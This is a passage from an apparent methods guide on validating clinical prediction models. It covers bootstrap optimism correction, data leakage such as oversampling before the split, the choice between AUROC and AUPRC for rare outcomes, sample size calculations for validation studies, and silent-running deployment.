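where A(m, s) is the AUROC of model m in patients s, m₀ is the original model, s₀ is the original patients, m_b and s_b are the model and patients of bootstrap sample b, and B is the number of samples. Suppose the cohort's model has an apparent AUROC of 0.80. If the bootstrap models average 0.82 in their own samples and 0.77 in the original patients, the optimism is 0.05 and the corrected AUROC is 0.75. Developers can correct the calibration slope in the same way, and then multiply the model's weights by the corrected slope to make its predictions less extreme.

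Step 3 is the weak point because a typical bootstrap sample includes about 63% of the original patients, so the new model is tested mostly on patients it was trained on. This matters little for a logistic regression with a few parameters, but a flexible model can memorise individual patients.

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, found this problem in a random forest that predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They built it on 9.6 million visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide, and then tested it on 3.8 million later visits:

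| Method | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap correction | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.89) |
| Cross-validation | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85) |
| Later visits | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) |

Coley and colleagues tuned the random forest once instead of in every bootstrap sample. That probably explains little of the error, because they compared only 12 settings and took the same shortcut in cross-validation.

The .632+ estimator, another version of the bootstrap, also tests each model on the patients left out of its sample and gives those results more weight when overfitting is severe. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide for cancer doctors, suggests this estimator for small samples.

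The methods also differ in how much computing they need. In the table, each round of tuning is assumed to compare 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation, which takes 101 fits.

| Procedure in the invented cohort | Patients in the final model | Deaths used for testing | Models to fit, no tuning | Models to fit, with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 70:30 split | 1,400 | 30 | 1 | 101 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation (nested if tuning) | 2,000 | 100 | 11 | 1,111 |
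| Bootstrap with 500 samples | 2,000 | 100 | 501 | 50,601 |

For an ordinary logistic regression, any of these methods runs in seconds or minutes. For a tuned machine-learning model, nested cross-validation is usually better because it takes less computation and is less vulnerable to memorisation.

If the records come from several hospitals, the developers can use each hospital as a fold. This is called internal-external cross-validation, and it shows whether performance varies between places. Collins and colleagues describe its use for a covid-19 model built on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. When the researchers held out each region in turn, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

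### Repeating every step

Whichever method they use, developers must repeat every data-dependent step within each training portion. These steps include selecting predictors, tuning, filling in missing values, rebalancing and scaling. Developers can make a choice once if they base it only on earlier studies or medical knowledge, because it does not use the patients' data.

Suppose the hospital also measured 500 blood proteins, none of them related to death. With 100 deaths and 1,900 survivors, the best of the 500 would have an AUROC of about 0.6 by chance. If the developers pick that protein using all the patients and then cross-validate a model based on it, the AUROC will again be about 0.6. The protein looks good in every fold because they chose it for its performance in those same patients. If they instead repeat the selection within each training portion, they will often pick a different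 protein, and the AUROC will be about 0.5.

This mistake is a form of data leakage. According to *bioLeak* (2026), it has been known in genetics since at least 2002, when Ambroise and McLachlan published on it. But people often see selecting predictors as data cleaning rather than as part of building the model.

### Why small studies report higher accuracy

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Half of the studies had 80 participants or fewer. Reported accuracy fell as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. More data should make a model more accurate, so the decline suggests that many of the small studies overstated their accuracy.

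To look for a cause, the researchers simulated two equal groups of people and gave each person 50 random numbers as features, so no unbiased test could average more than 50% accuracy. They selected a subset of the features before building each model. They varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000 and ran each test 50 times.

Selecting features and tuning the model on all the data before cross-validating gave accuracy well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but remained at 1,000 people. With nested cross-validation or a proper split, accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes. In a separate example with only ten people, a model tuned on all ten classified the two test cases correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that had not seen those two.

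Selecting features on all the data caused most of the inflation in accuracy. The inflation appeared at every sample size, even when Vabalas and colleagues kept the tuning separate. When only the tuning used all the data, the effect was smaller. Accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine, and at 2% for logistic regression. Demircioğlu found a larger effect from choosing among model versions, but compared many more kinds of model on data with far more features.

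They also tried data in which 10 of the 50 features carried real information. With nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 people. With the flawed method, accuracy was often 100% in samples of fewer than 60 people and did not rise with sample size as it normally would. A field that used the flawed method would therefore produce the kind of pattern seen in the autism studies.

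Publication bias can also produce this pattern, even if every study tests its model correctly. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 65%. In tests on 80 people, its measured accuracy will usually fall between about 55% and 75%. In tests on 800 people, the range narrows to between about 62% and 68%. If journals publish only results above 70%, about one in six of the small studies will qualify, with an average accuracy of about 73%, and almost none of the large studies will. Readers will then see high accuracy in small studies. Collins and colleagues are almost certain that publication bias affects external validation studies.

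Researchers can create the same bias within a single study by trying many models and reporting the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this on 2,047 general datasets, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 records. Choosing the model that did best on the test data raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average. Reporting the best of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that controls a program's random choices, raised it by 0.045. The gain from choosing the best seed disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 records.

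The autism survey cannot show how much each cause contributed. Small studies may also have recruited clearer cases at a single clinic, which would make their task easier.

The conditions that produce the pattern were still common in October 2026. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviewed 25 studies, most of which had fewer than 100 participants. The studies often selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation, and few made clear whether they had kept each person's data in only one of the training and test sets. One reported an accuracy of 98.7%. Walle and Bargshady did not calculate whether accuracy fell as sample size increased, but they cite research on psychiatric brain scans in which small studies reported accuracies of up to 95%, while large studies of the same question found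 about 60% to 65%.

### Predicting preterm birth with SMOTE

In 2008, researchers published 300 recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Thirty-eight of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Many teams used the recordings to build models that predict preterm birth, and several reported near-perfect results, although doctors still find it very hard to predict.

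Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of these recordings. Eleven appeared to have oversampled the preterm cases before splitting the data, using SMOTE or a similar method. Eight others had tested their models on an artificially balanced subset, and two had cut recordings into segments, which is risky if segments from one woman end up in both the training and test sets. Only three used sound methods, and their results were modest. One reported 89% accuracy, when predicting a normal birth for everyone would have achieved 86%.

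SMOTE places each artificial case between two real ones, so using it before the split puts near-copies of test patients into the training data. Balancing 38 preterm cases against 262 others requires 224 artificial cases, or about 6 for every real one. In ten-fold cross-validation, about nine-tenths of these are in the training data each time, so a real preterm case in the test fold usually has several similar cases in the training data, all labelled preterm. About 85% of the preterm cases in the test fold are also artificial.

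Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 models, filling in any missing details as favourably as they could. They came close to the published results only when they oversampled before splitting:

| Analysis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| As published (7 studies that gave an AUROC) | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling before the split (same 7) | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Rebuilt, oversampling only the training data (all 11) | 0.47 to 0.62 |
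| Rebuilt, no oversampling (all 11) | 0.43 to 0.58 |

Most of the corrected models were little better than chance. Correct oversampling raised the AUROC slightly in all 11 cases, but every model used the same 38 preterm births, so this is weak evidence that oversampling helps. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.65, even after the researchers tried and tuned 19 oversampling methods.

They also generated 10,000 random data points and randomly labelled 10% of them as events. The AUROC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data and 0.48 when they applied it only to the training data.

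Blagus and Lusa had measured the same problem in 2015, using decision trees on random data. With 100 patients, simple oversampling before cross-validation raised the AUROC by 0.40, and SMOTE raised it by 0.11 to 0.29, depending on how many artificial cases it added. Undersampling before cross-validation caused no bias, because it creates no copies.

Some researchers still oversample their data before cross-validation. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that this raised the AUROC by up to 0.34 in 15 radiomic datasets, with the largest effects where the outcome was rarest. Of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned imbalance or resampling, 5 had probably made this mistake. One earlier paper claimed an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on CT scans, but Demircioğlu estimates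 that the true value could be between 0.65 and 0.70.

Software can prevent this error. In tidymodels, a collection of R packages, developers can make SMOTE a step in the modelling workflow. The software then applies SMOTE to each training portion but not to the test patients.

### Imputing or scaling before the split

Developers often fill in missing values or put all predictors on a common scale before they split the data into training and test sets. This lets test patients influence the training data, for example by shifting the median that replaces a missing lactate value. But the effect is usually tiny, because these steps do not use the outcome.

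*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared analyses containing five kinds of leakage with correct analyses of the same data, using eight datasets and three types of model.

| Leak | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling with all the data | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.001 |
| Adding copies of a fifth of the test records to the training data | +0.015 |
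| Selecting predictors with all the data | +0.019 |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome in all the data | +0.024 |

The last leak would occur if the hospital replaced each surgeon's name with the death rate among that surgeon's patients, including those in the test set. Sharma found that this kind of leak raised the AUROC by 0.059 when each category had about 2 records, but by 0.006 when each had about 50.

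Roth also found that scaling before the split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Selecting predictors using all the data raised it by 0.018 on average in datasets with more than one predictor for every ten records. These figures probably understate the inflation in small clinical studies, because several of Sharma's datasets were so easy to classify that the AUROC had almost no room to rise, and only one was clearly medical.

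There is an argument for imputing before cross-validation. Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020), in *When to Impute?*, found that this made performance look slightly too good but made the estimate less variable. Overall, the estimate was closer to the true performance, and the models developers chose with it were about as good. Mi and colleagues, however, consider imputing inside each bootstrap sample the only acceptable approach for a prediction model.

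If an imputation method ignores the outcome and takes days to run, developers can defensibly impute once, before the split, but they should report it. If the method uses the outcome, they should never impute before the split, because the filled-in values would carry information about the test patients' outcomes, as probably happened in the pminternal tutorial. Median or regression imputation takes almost no time to repeat for each split, so there is no reason to risk imputing beforehand.

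### Several records from one patient

Hospital data often contain several records per patient, such as repeated admissions, scans or hourly measurements. If one patient's records are split between the training and test data, a flexible model can recognise the patient instead of learning what predicts the outcome. In the ventilator study described earlier, each child contributed 56 four-hour periods on average, so a random split of the periods would put almost every child in both sets.

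The solution is to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) extends this to anything derived from the same source, such as rotated copies of an X-ray, and advises removing duplicates before the split. Bootstrapping should also draw whole patients, as Coley and colleagues did.

Sharma's experiment with copied records gives a rough idea of how much a careless split can inflate results. The copies raised the AUROC by 0.026 for random forests but only 0.007 for logistic regression, which is less able to memorise individual records. Real records from one patient are less alike than exact copies, which should reduce the inflation. But Sharma copied only a fifth of the test records, and a careless split can affect nearly every patient, so the inflation in a clinical study could be larger.

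Records from the same period can cause a similar problem. A random split lets the model learn from patients admitted after those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. Roth found that this raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average in 14 datasets with real dates.

### Protecting the test from repeated use

Even a correct split loses its value if the developers keep checking results on the test data. Each time they change a predictor or a threshold after seeing the result, the model fits the test patients a little better. *Model validation in machine learning* calls this test-set erosion. A warning sign is that test results improve with each version of the analysis while results on independent data do not. The guide recommends fixing all decisions before opening the test data, and finding new test patients if the old ones have already informed those decisions.

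For the invented cohort, the developers could list the models and settings they plan to compare, then put every step into one program and run nested cross-validation several times, with new folds each time. They should report the average result and the number of models they tried, including those that did badly.

They can also check the program by shuffling the 100 deaths at random among the 2,000 patients and running everything again. No predictor is then related to death, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A single shuffle could easily give 0.45 or 0.55, so they should average the results of about 20 shuffles. If the average is clearly above 0.5, some step is probably using the test patients' outcomes. The check cannot detect a predictor that was not yet available when the prediction is made, such as the highest lactate of the whole stay, because shuffling breaks its link with death as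 well.

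## Choosing measures and test size when the outcome is rare

In the invented cohort of 2,000 patients, a model that predicts survival for everyone is correct for 1,900, so its accuracy is 95%, but it identifies none of the 100 deaths. The model from the first section, which flags 40 patients who died and 200 who survived at a 10% threshold, is correct for 1,740, so its accuracy is 87%. A hospital that chose between them by accuracy would pick the model that identifies no deaths.

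Accuracy counts a missed death and a false alarm equally, while the hospital's 10% threshold implies that a missed death is nine times as bad. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper if a model that predicts wrong risks can score better, on average, than one that predicts the correct risks. Accuracy is improper at any threshold other than 50%. For example, if the hospital divided all its predicted risks by ten, no patient would reach the 10% threshold, and accuracy would rise from 87% to 95%.

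The same thing happened with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, it predicted too few cancers, with an O:E ratio of 1.23. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated its risks. The Brier score and the other measures that are best only when the predicted risks are correct improved, but accuracy and the F1 score got worse.

The F1 score also depends on which outcome the researchers call the event. Suppose the hospital had a much better model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For the same predictions, its F1 score would be 0.43 with death as the event and 0.94 with survival.

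### Balanced test sets

Some researchers test a model on equal numbers of patients with and without the event. The table shows how this affects the better model's results.

| | Half the patients die | 5% of patients die |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 190 of 1,900 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 30% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.394 | 0.029 |
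| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 0.444 | −0.056 |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, but the PPV also depends on the event fraction, φ:

PPV = sensitivity × φ / [sensitivity × φ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − φ)]

A doctor who expected nine out of ten alerts to be right would find that seven out of ten were false.

The net benefit at the real event fraction is 80/2,000 − (190/2,000) × 1/9, or 0.029, which is better than flagging nobody or everyone. In the balanced test set, flagging everyone appears best, because so few patients there can be false positives. The balanced test would therefore lead the hospital to reject a useful model.

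If a paper reports only a balanced test, readers can put its sensitivity and specificity into the formula with their own event fraction. Researchers who cannot check every survivor's record can test on all the deaths and a random sample of the survivors, then weight the sampled survivors to represent all of them. If they sampled 100 of the 1,900 survivors, each would count 19 times.

### The precision-recall curve

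The precision-recall curve plots precision (the PPV) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. As the threshold falls, the model finds more of the events, but its precision usually falls. Researchers often calculate the area under the curve, the AUPRC, as the average precision. They go down the list of patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, note the precision each time they reach a patient with the event, and average these values.

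A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the event fraction, but its AUPRC equals the event fraction. This baseline AUPRC is 0.05 in the cohort and 0.5 in a balanced test set. If the logits of the predicted risks are normally distributed, as in the earlier rebalancing example, a model with an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUPRC of about 0.16 in the cohort and 0.74 in a balanced set. The AUPRC of 0.16 is about three times the cohort's baseline, but readers can't tell that unless the paper also gives the event fraction.

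### Whether the AUPRC should replace the AUROC

Many machine-learning researchers prefer the AUPRC for rare outcomes because a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a model with 1,000 events and either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, and at a sensitivity of 50% the model flagged 16% of the non-events. That meant 160 false positives among 1,000 non-events and 1,600 among 10,000, so precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

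They also showed that AUROC and AUPRC can rank models differently. In a dataset with 111 real microRNA genes and 13,444 other candidates, the tool RNAmicro had an AUROC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but a higher AUPRC (0.106), because more of its top-ranked candidates were real genes.

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar argument about scores that warn of a patient's deterioration. It puts the rate of deterioration at 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, only about one in seven alerts would be correct for a score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision alongside the AUROC for this reason.

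Critics reply that the AUROC is not inflated, because it is meant to measure ranking, not precision. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three models at event fractions of 1%, 10% and 50%. Each model's typical AUROC stayed the same, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline from the AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect, so researchers cannot fairly compare AUPRCs from datasets with different event fractions.

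For people who care mainly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, such as the area under the part of the curve where the model flags at most 10% of non-events. Van Calster and colleagues object that this kind of limit has no basis in decision theory, because the acceptable false positive rate depends on the event fraction and the sensitivity.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two measures differ:

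AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − φ) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

Here t is the predicted risk of a randomly chosen patient with the event, and E is the average over such patients. FPR(t) is the share of patients without the event whose predicted risk is above t, and F(t) is the same share among all patients. Dividing by F(t) gives much more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where F(t) is small.

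Suppose the highest-ranked patient in the cohort survived and the second died. Swapping them raises the precision at that death from 1/2 to 1, which raises the average precision by 0.005. If the 80th death is in 1,001st place, just below a survivor, swapping those two raises the average precision by less than 0.000001. Each swap corrects the order of one of the 190,000 pairs, so both raise the AUROC by the same amount.

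McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when a company chooses a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend the AUROC when missing a case is worse than a false positive, as in cancer screening, and for comparing models before anyone knows how a hospital will use them. Some medical developers still select models by AUPRC simply because the outcome is rare, as in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025).

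Selecting models by AUPRC can also favour patient groups in which the event is more common, because more of their members are near the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event fractions of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking. When they kept the changes that most improved AUPRC, ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. When they used AUROC instead, ranking improved in both. On four public datasets, one of them clinical, the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the groups' event fractions differed most.

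Papers often claim without evidence that the AUPRC is better for rare outcomes. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Doctors need to know how many alerts will be false, as Saito and Rehmsmeier rightly argue. The PPV measures this directly, either at the hospital's own threshold or among the patients a team has time to see. The AUPRC instead averages precision over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. It can be a useful addition when the top of the ranking matters most, but a rare outcome alone is not a reason to replace the AUROC with it.

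### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the costs of mistakes correctly. Seventeen measures met both requirements, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither. The AUPRC failed the second because it ignores true negatives, which mixes ranking with an unstated judgement about costs. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that every study report:

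- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with decision curve analysis
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event.

Researchers can also report sensitivity with specificity, or the PPV with the negative predictive value, as descriptive measures. In the cohort, the last plot would show that most of the patients who died had a predicted risk below 10%, which is easy to miss when looking only at the AUROC of 0.75.

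Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. The next table gives three points on the curve for the model expected from the cohort, which has an AUROC of 0.75 and well-calibrated risks.

| Threshold | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
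|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68 | 600 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 200 | 0.009 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 12 | 33 | 0.002 | −0.188 |

The model is better than either default at all three thresholds, but at 20% it adds very little. A hospital that would act only on patients with a risk that high might decide the software was not worth the effort.

### How uncertain a small test is

If the developers hold out 20% of the cohort for testing, the test set has 400 patients and 20 deaths. The next table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for the expected model on a test set of this size and on one five times larger.

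| Measure and its true value | 400 patients, 20 deaths | 2,000 patients, 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| O:E ratio, 1 | 0.65 to 1.53 | 0.83 to 1.21 |
| Calibration slope, 1 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| Net benefit at 10%, 0.009 | −0.003 to 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.014 |

With 20 deaths, the developers could not tell a poor model from an excellent one. Even a million survivors would barely narrow the confidence interval for the AUROC, because the test set would still contain only 20 patients who died.

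Researchers disagree about whether the interval for net benefit matters. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for every measure except those of clinical usefulness, where they note a recent debate. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) argues that a hospital should choose whichever option has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. On this view, a hospital with an estimate of 0.009 should use the model even if the interval includes 0. The interval is still useful for deciding whether to collect more data first.

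### Calculating the size of a validation study

The traditional rule for external validation is at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace it with a calculation for each model. Researchers choose a target width for the 95% confidence interval of each of four measures, calculate the number of patients each measure needs, and use the largest number. The target standard error (SE) is the target width divided by 3.92.

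For the O:E ratio, the number of patients is

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For the calibration slope, the formula simplifies to

n = 1 / (SE² × I × V)

where I is the average of p(1 − p) over all patients, p is a patient's predicted risk, and V is the variance of the logits of the predicted risks, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p).

For an AUROC of C, software finds the n that gives the required standard error in a formula by Newcombe:

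SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / [n² × φ(1 − φ)]

The fourth measure is standardised net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the event fraction, so that its maximum is 1:

n = (1/SE²) × [Se(1 − Se)/φ + w² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − φ) + w² × (1 − Sp)²/(φ(1 − φ))]

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity at threshold t, and w is (1 − φ)/φ × t/(1 − t).

Riley and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts which adults admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. The model had done well in 8,239 patients in London but needed retesting after vaccines arrived. They assumed an event fraction of 43%, an AUROC of 0.77, good calibration and the same spread of predicted risks as in London. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formulas for the invented cohort, with normally distributed logits.

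| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | Covid-19 model: patients (events) | Invented cohort: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.22 for covid-19, 0.40 for the cohort | 423 (182) | 1,825 (91) |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 (408) | 4,500 (225) |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 (149) | 1,910 (96) |
| Standardised net benefit | 0.2 | 407 (175) at a 30% threshold | 2,410 (121) at a 10% threshold |

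The covid-19 study therefore needs 949 patients, and a study like the cohort needs about 4,500. The cohort's 100 deaths satisfy the traditional rule, but they are fewer than half of what the calibration slope requires. (Newcombe's formula gives slightly narrower intervals than the approximation behind the earlier table.)

The free package pmvalsampsize does these calculations. Its users have to guess how the model will perform, and Riley and colleagues suggest starting from the optimism-corrected results of the development study. They also suggest assuming good calibration, because this leads to a larger sample. If researchers expect 5% of patients to have no outcome or no prediction, they need to recruit 999 patients instead of 949. If they have to use an existing dataset, they can run the calculation in reverse to see how wide the intervals will be before they pay for the data.

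### Why the calibration slope needs the most patients

The O:E ratio requires only the number of events and the sum of the predicted risks. The slope depends on how the event rate changes as predicted risk rises, so researchers need enough events across the whole range of risks to estimate it. When the outcome is rare, most patients have similar, low risks, and few have high ones. In the cohort, I is only about 0.045, compared with a maximum of 0.25 when every predicted risk is 50%.

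The spread of the predictions matters as much as the number of events. If the standard deviation of the logits were half as large, V would be a quarter as large, and the study would need about four times as many patients. This is one reason no fixed number of events works for every model. In simulations, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 events and 200 non-events could give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration.

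Riley and colleagues recommend checking the chosen size by simulation. They generated 100 validation studies in which the covid-19 model was perfectly calibrated, and drew a calibration curve for each. With 100 patients per study, the observed event rate for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30%. With 949 patients, the curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Narrowing the interval for the slope to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients. The curves would still differ by about 5 to 10 points, so the extra recruitment might be hard to justify. At a minimum, the curves should be close together around the decision threshold.

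A larger test set cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from building the model on a limited sample. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) separate this uncertainty from the uncertainty due to the size of the test set. They draw many plausible versions of the model, for example by bootstrapping the development data, and evaluate each on the same test patients. The variance of the results between versions reflects uncertainty about the model, and the average of the usual variances calculated for each version reflects the size of the test set.

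In their example, uncertainty about the model made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope. Even an infinitely large test set would have narrowed the combined interval for the slope by only about 12%. A hospital that will use one fixed model still needs the ordinary interval, which describes that model. The combined interval is more useful for deciding whether to spend money on a larger test set or on rebuilding the model with more data.

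### Subgroups

A test set that is large enough overall may be far too small to show whether a model works for women, an ethnic minority or patients over 80. If a group makes up a fifth of admissions and needs the same 4,500 patients, the study needs 22,500 admissions. Many groups need more than 4,500 patients because their members resemble one another, so their predicted risks are less spread out. If the standard deviation of the logits were a quarter smaller in patients over 80, the study would need roughly 8,000 of them, or 40,000 admissions if they made up a fifth of the total.

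In the earlier mean-filling example, the O:E ratio of 0.67 among the 600 patients without a lactate result is based on only 9 deaths, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.28. The developers could not tell from these patients alone whether the model overestimated their risk or the low number of deaths was due to chance.

Net benefit is also hard to compare between subgroups, because its maximum is the event fraction. A perfect model would score 0.10 in a group where 10% die and 0.02 in a group where 2% die. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out that treating nobody scores 0 in every group, even if one group is much sicker than another. It proposes a version that adds the model's net benefit, weighted by how much treatment helps, to the share of each group without the event.

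## Prospective validation, from silent running to randomised trials

Researchers can use old records to measure how accurately a model would have predicted past deaths. They need new patients to find out whether the model will receive the data it needs at the moment of admission, and whether patients do better when doctors see its predictions. They usually proceed in stages, since the later ones cost more and carry more risk.

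| Stage | What it can show | Main measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later patients from the same hospital | Whether the model still works after patients and treatments change | AUROC, calibration, net benefit | Whether it works elsewhere |
| Other hospitals | Whether it works with different patients, equipment and coding | The same, for each hospital separately | Whether live data match the records |
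| Silent running | Whether it works on live data | The same, plus missing inputs, delays, failed runs and number of alerts | How staff will respond |
| Early supervised use | Whether staff understand the output and act on it | Response times, ignored alerts and the reasons, safety incidents | Whether patients benefit |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better with the model than without it | Deaths, complications, harms, workload | Whether the benefit will last or occur elsewhere |

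### Later patients and other hospitals

To test the model on later patients, the cohort's developers could wait a year and then extract the new admissions. Collins and colleagues advise against saving time by building the model on the older admissions and holding back the newest, because the model would then reflect outdated care. Building it on the newest admissions and testing it on the older ones is no better, since the test would measure the model's performance on past patients. Developers could instead use temporal recalibration, which estimates the predictors' weights from all the years but the baseline risk from only the most recent period.

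Models are often poorly calibrated when tested at other hospitals. Collins and colleagues give the example of the Framingham score, a model of cardiovascular risk. When researchers tested it in the UK, it overestimated risk in men of all ages and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Researchers also sometimes test a model on whichever patients were easiest to obtain. Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation, which Collins and colleagues think encourages tests that are too small or unrepresentative to be meaningful.

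A few models have been tested on very large numbers of patients. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its developers built it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals. They tested it on 1,769,461 past admissions to 21 hospitals, and then on new admissions in 2023 and 2024.

In 2024, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues showed in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* how far performance can fall even between carefully run studies of similar treatments. They used data from 1,513 patients in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They built penalised regression models with 217 predictors to forecast which patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5.

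| Where they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| The same trial, by cross-validation | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, including teenagers in one and older adults in another. They may not have recorded what matters most, such as patients' social circumstances. And outcomes may depend heavily on the setting.

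Lack of data probably explains part of the failure too. Each trial had between 99 and 481 patients, far too few for 217 predictors, and even four trials combined had at most 1,414. The cross-validated result is also likely to be slightly too high, because it is the best score from 400 model settings. Remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%, so poor calibration could have lowered balanced accuracy even where a model ranked patients reasonably well. The study cannot separate these causes, but cross-validation within one trial was clearly a poor guide to performance in the next.

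### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the model scores patients in real time, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. Care stays the same, so researchers can compare the predictions with outcomes under normal treatment. They can also measure how often inputs are missing, how long each score takes and how many alerts staff would have received, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends.

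*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services over six months in 2024. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and calculated the results month by month.

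A silent run can also help explain why a model does worse on live patients. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a model silently at the University of Michigan from July 2020 to June 2021. Every day, it estimated each inpatient's risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. They had built the model on data from a research warehouse, which receives processed copies of hospital records a day to a week late. This was too late for daily predictions, so the team set up a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

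After the run, they extracted the same patients' data from the warehouse again, so they could separate the effect of the change in year from the effect of the change in data feed.

| Patients | Source of the data | Infections | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 157 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse, extracted afterwards | 188 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 188 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

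The total loss of AUROC is the loss over time plus the loss from the feed:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

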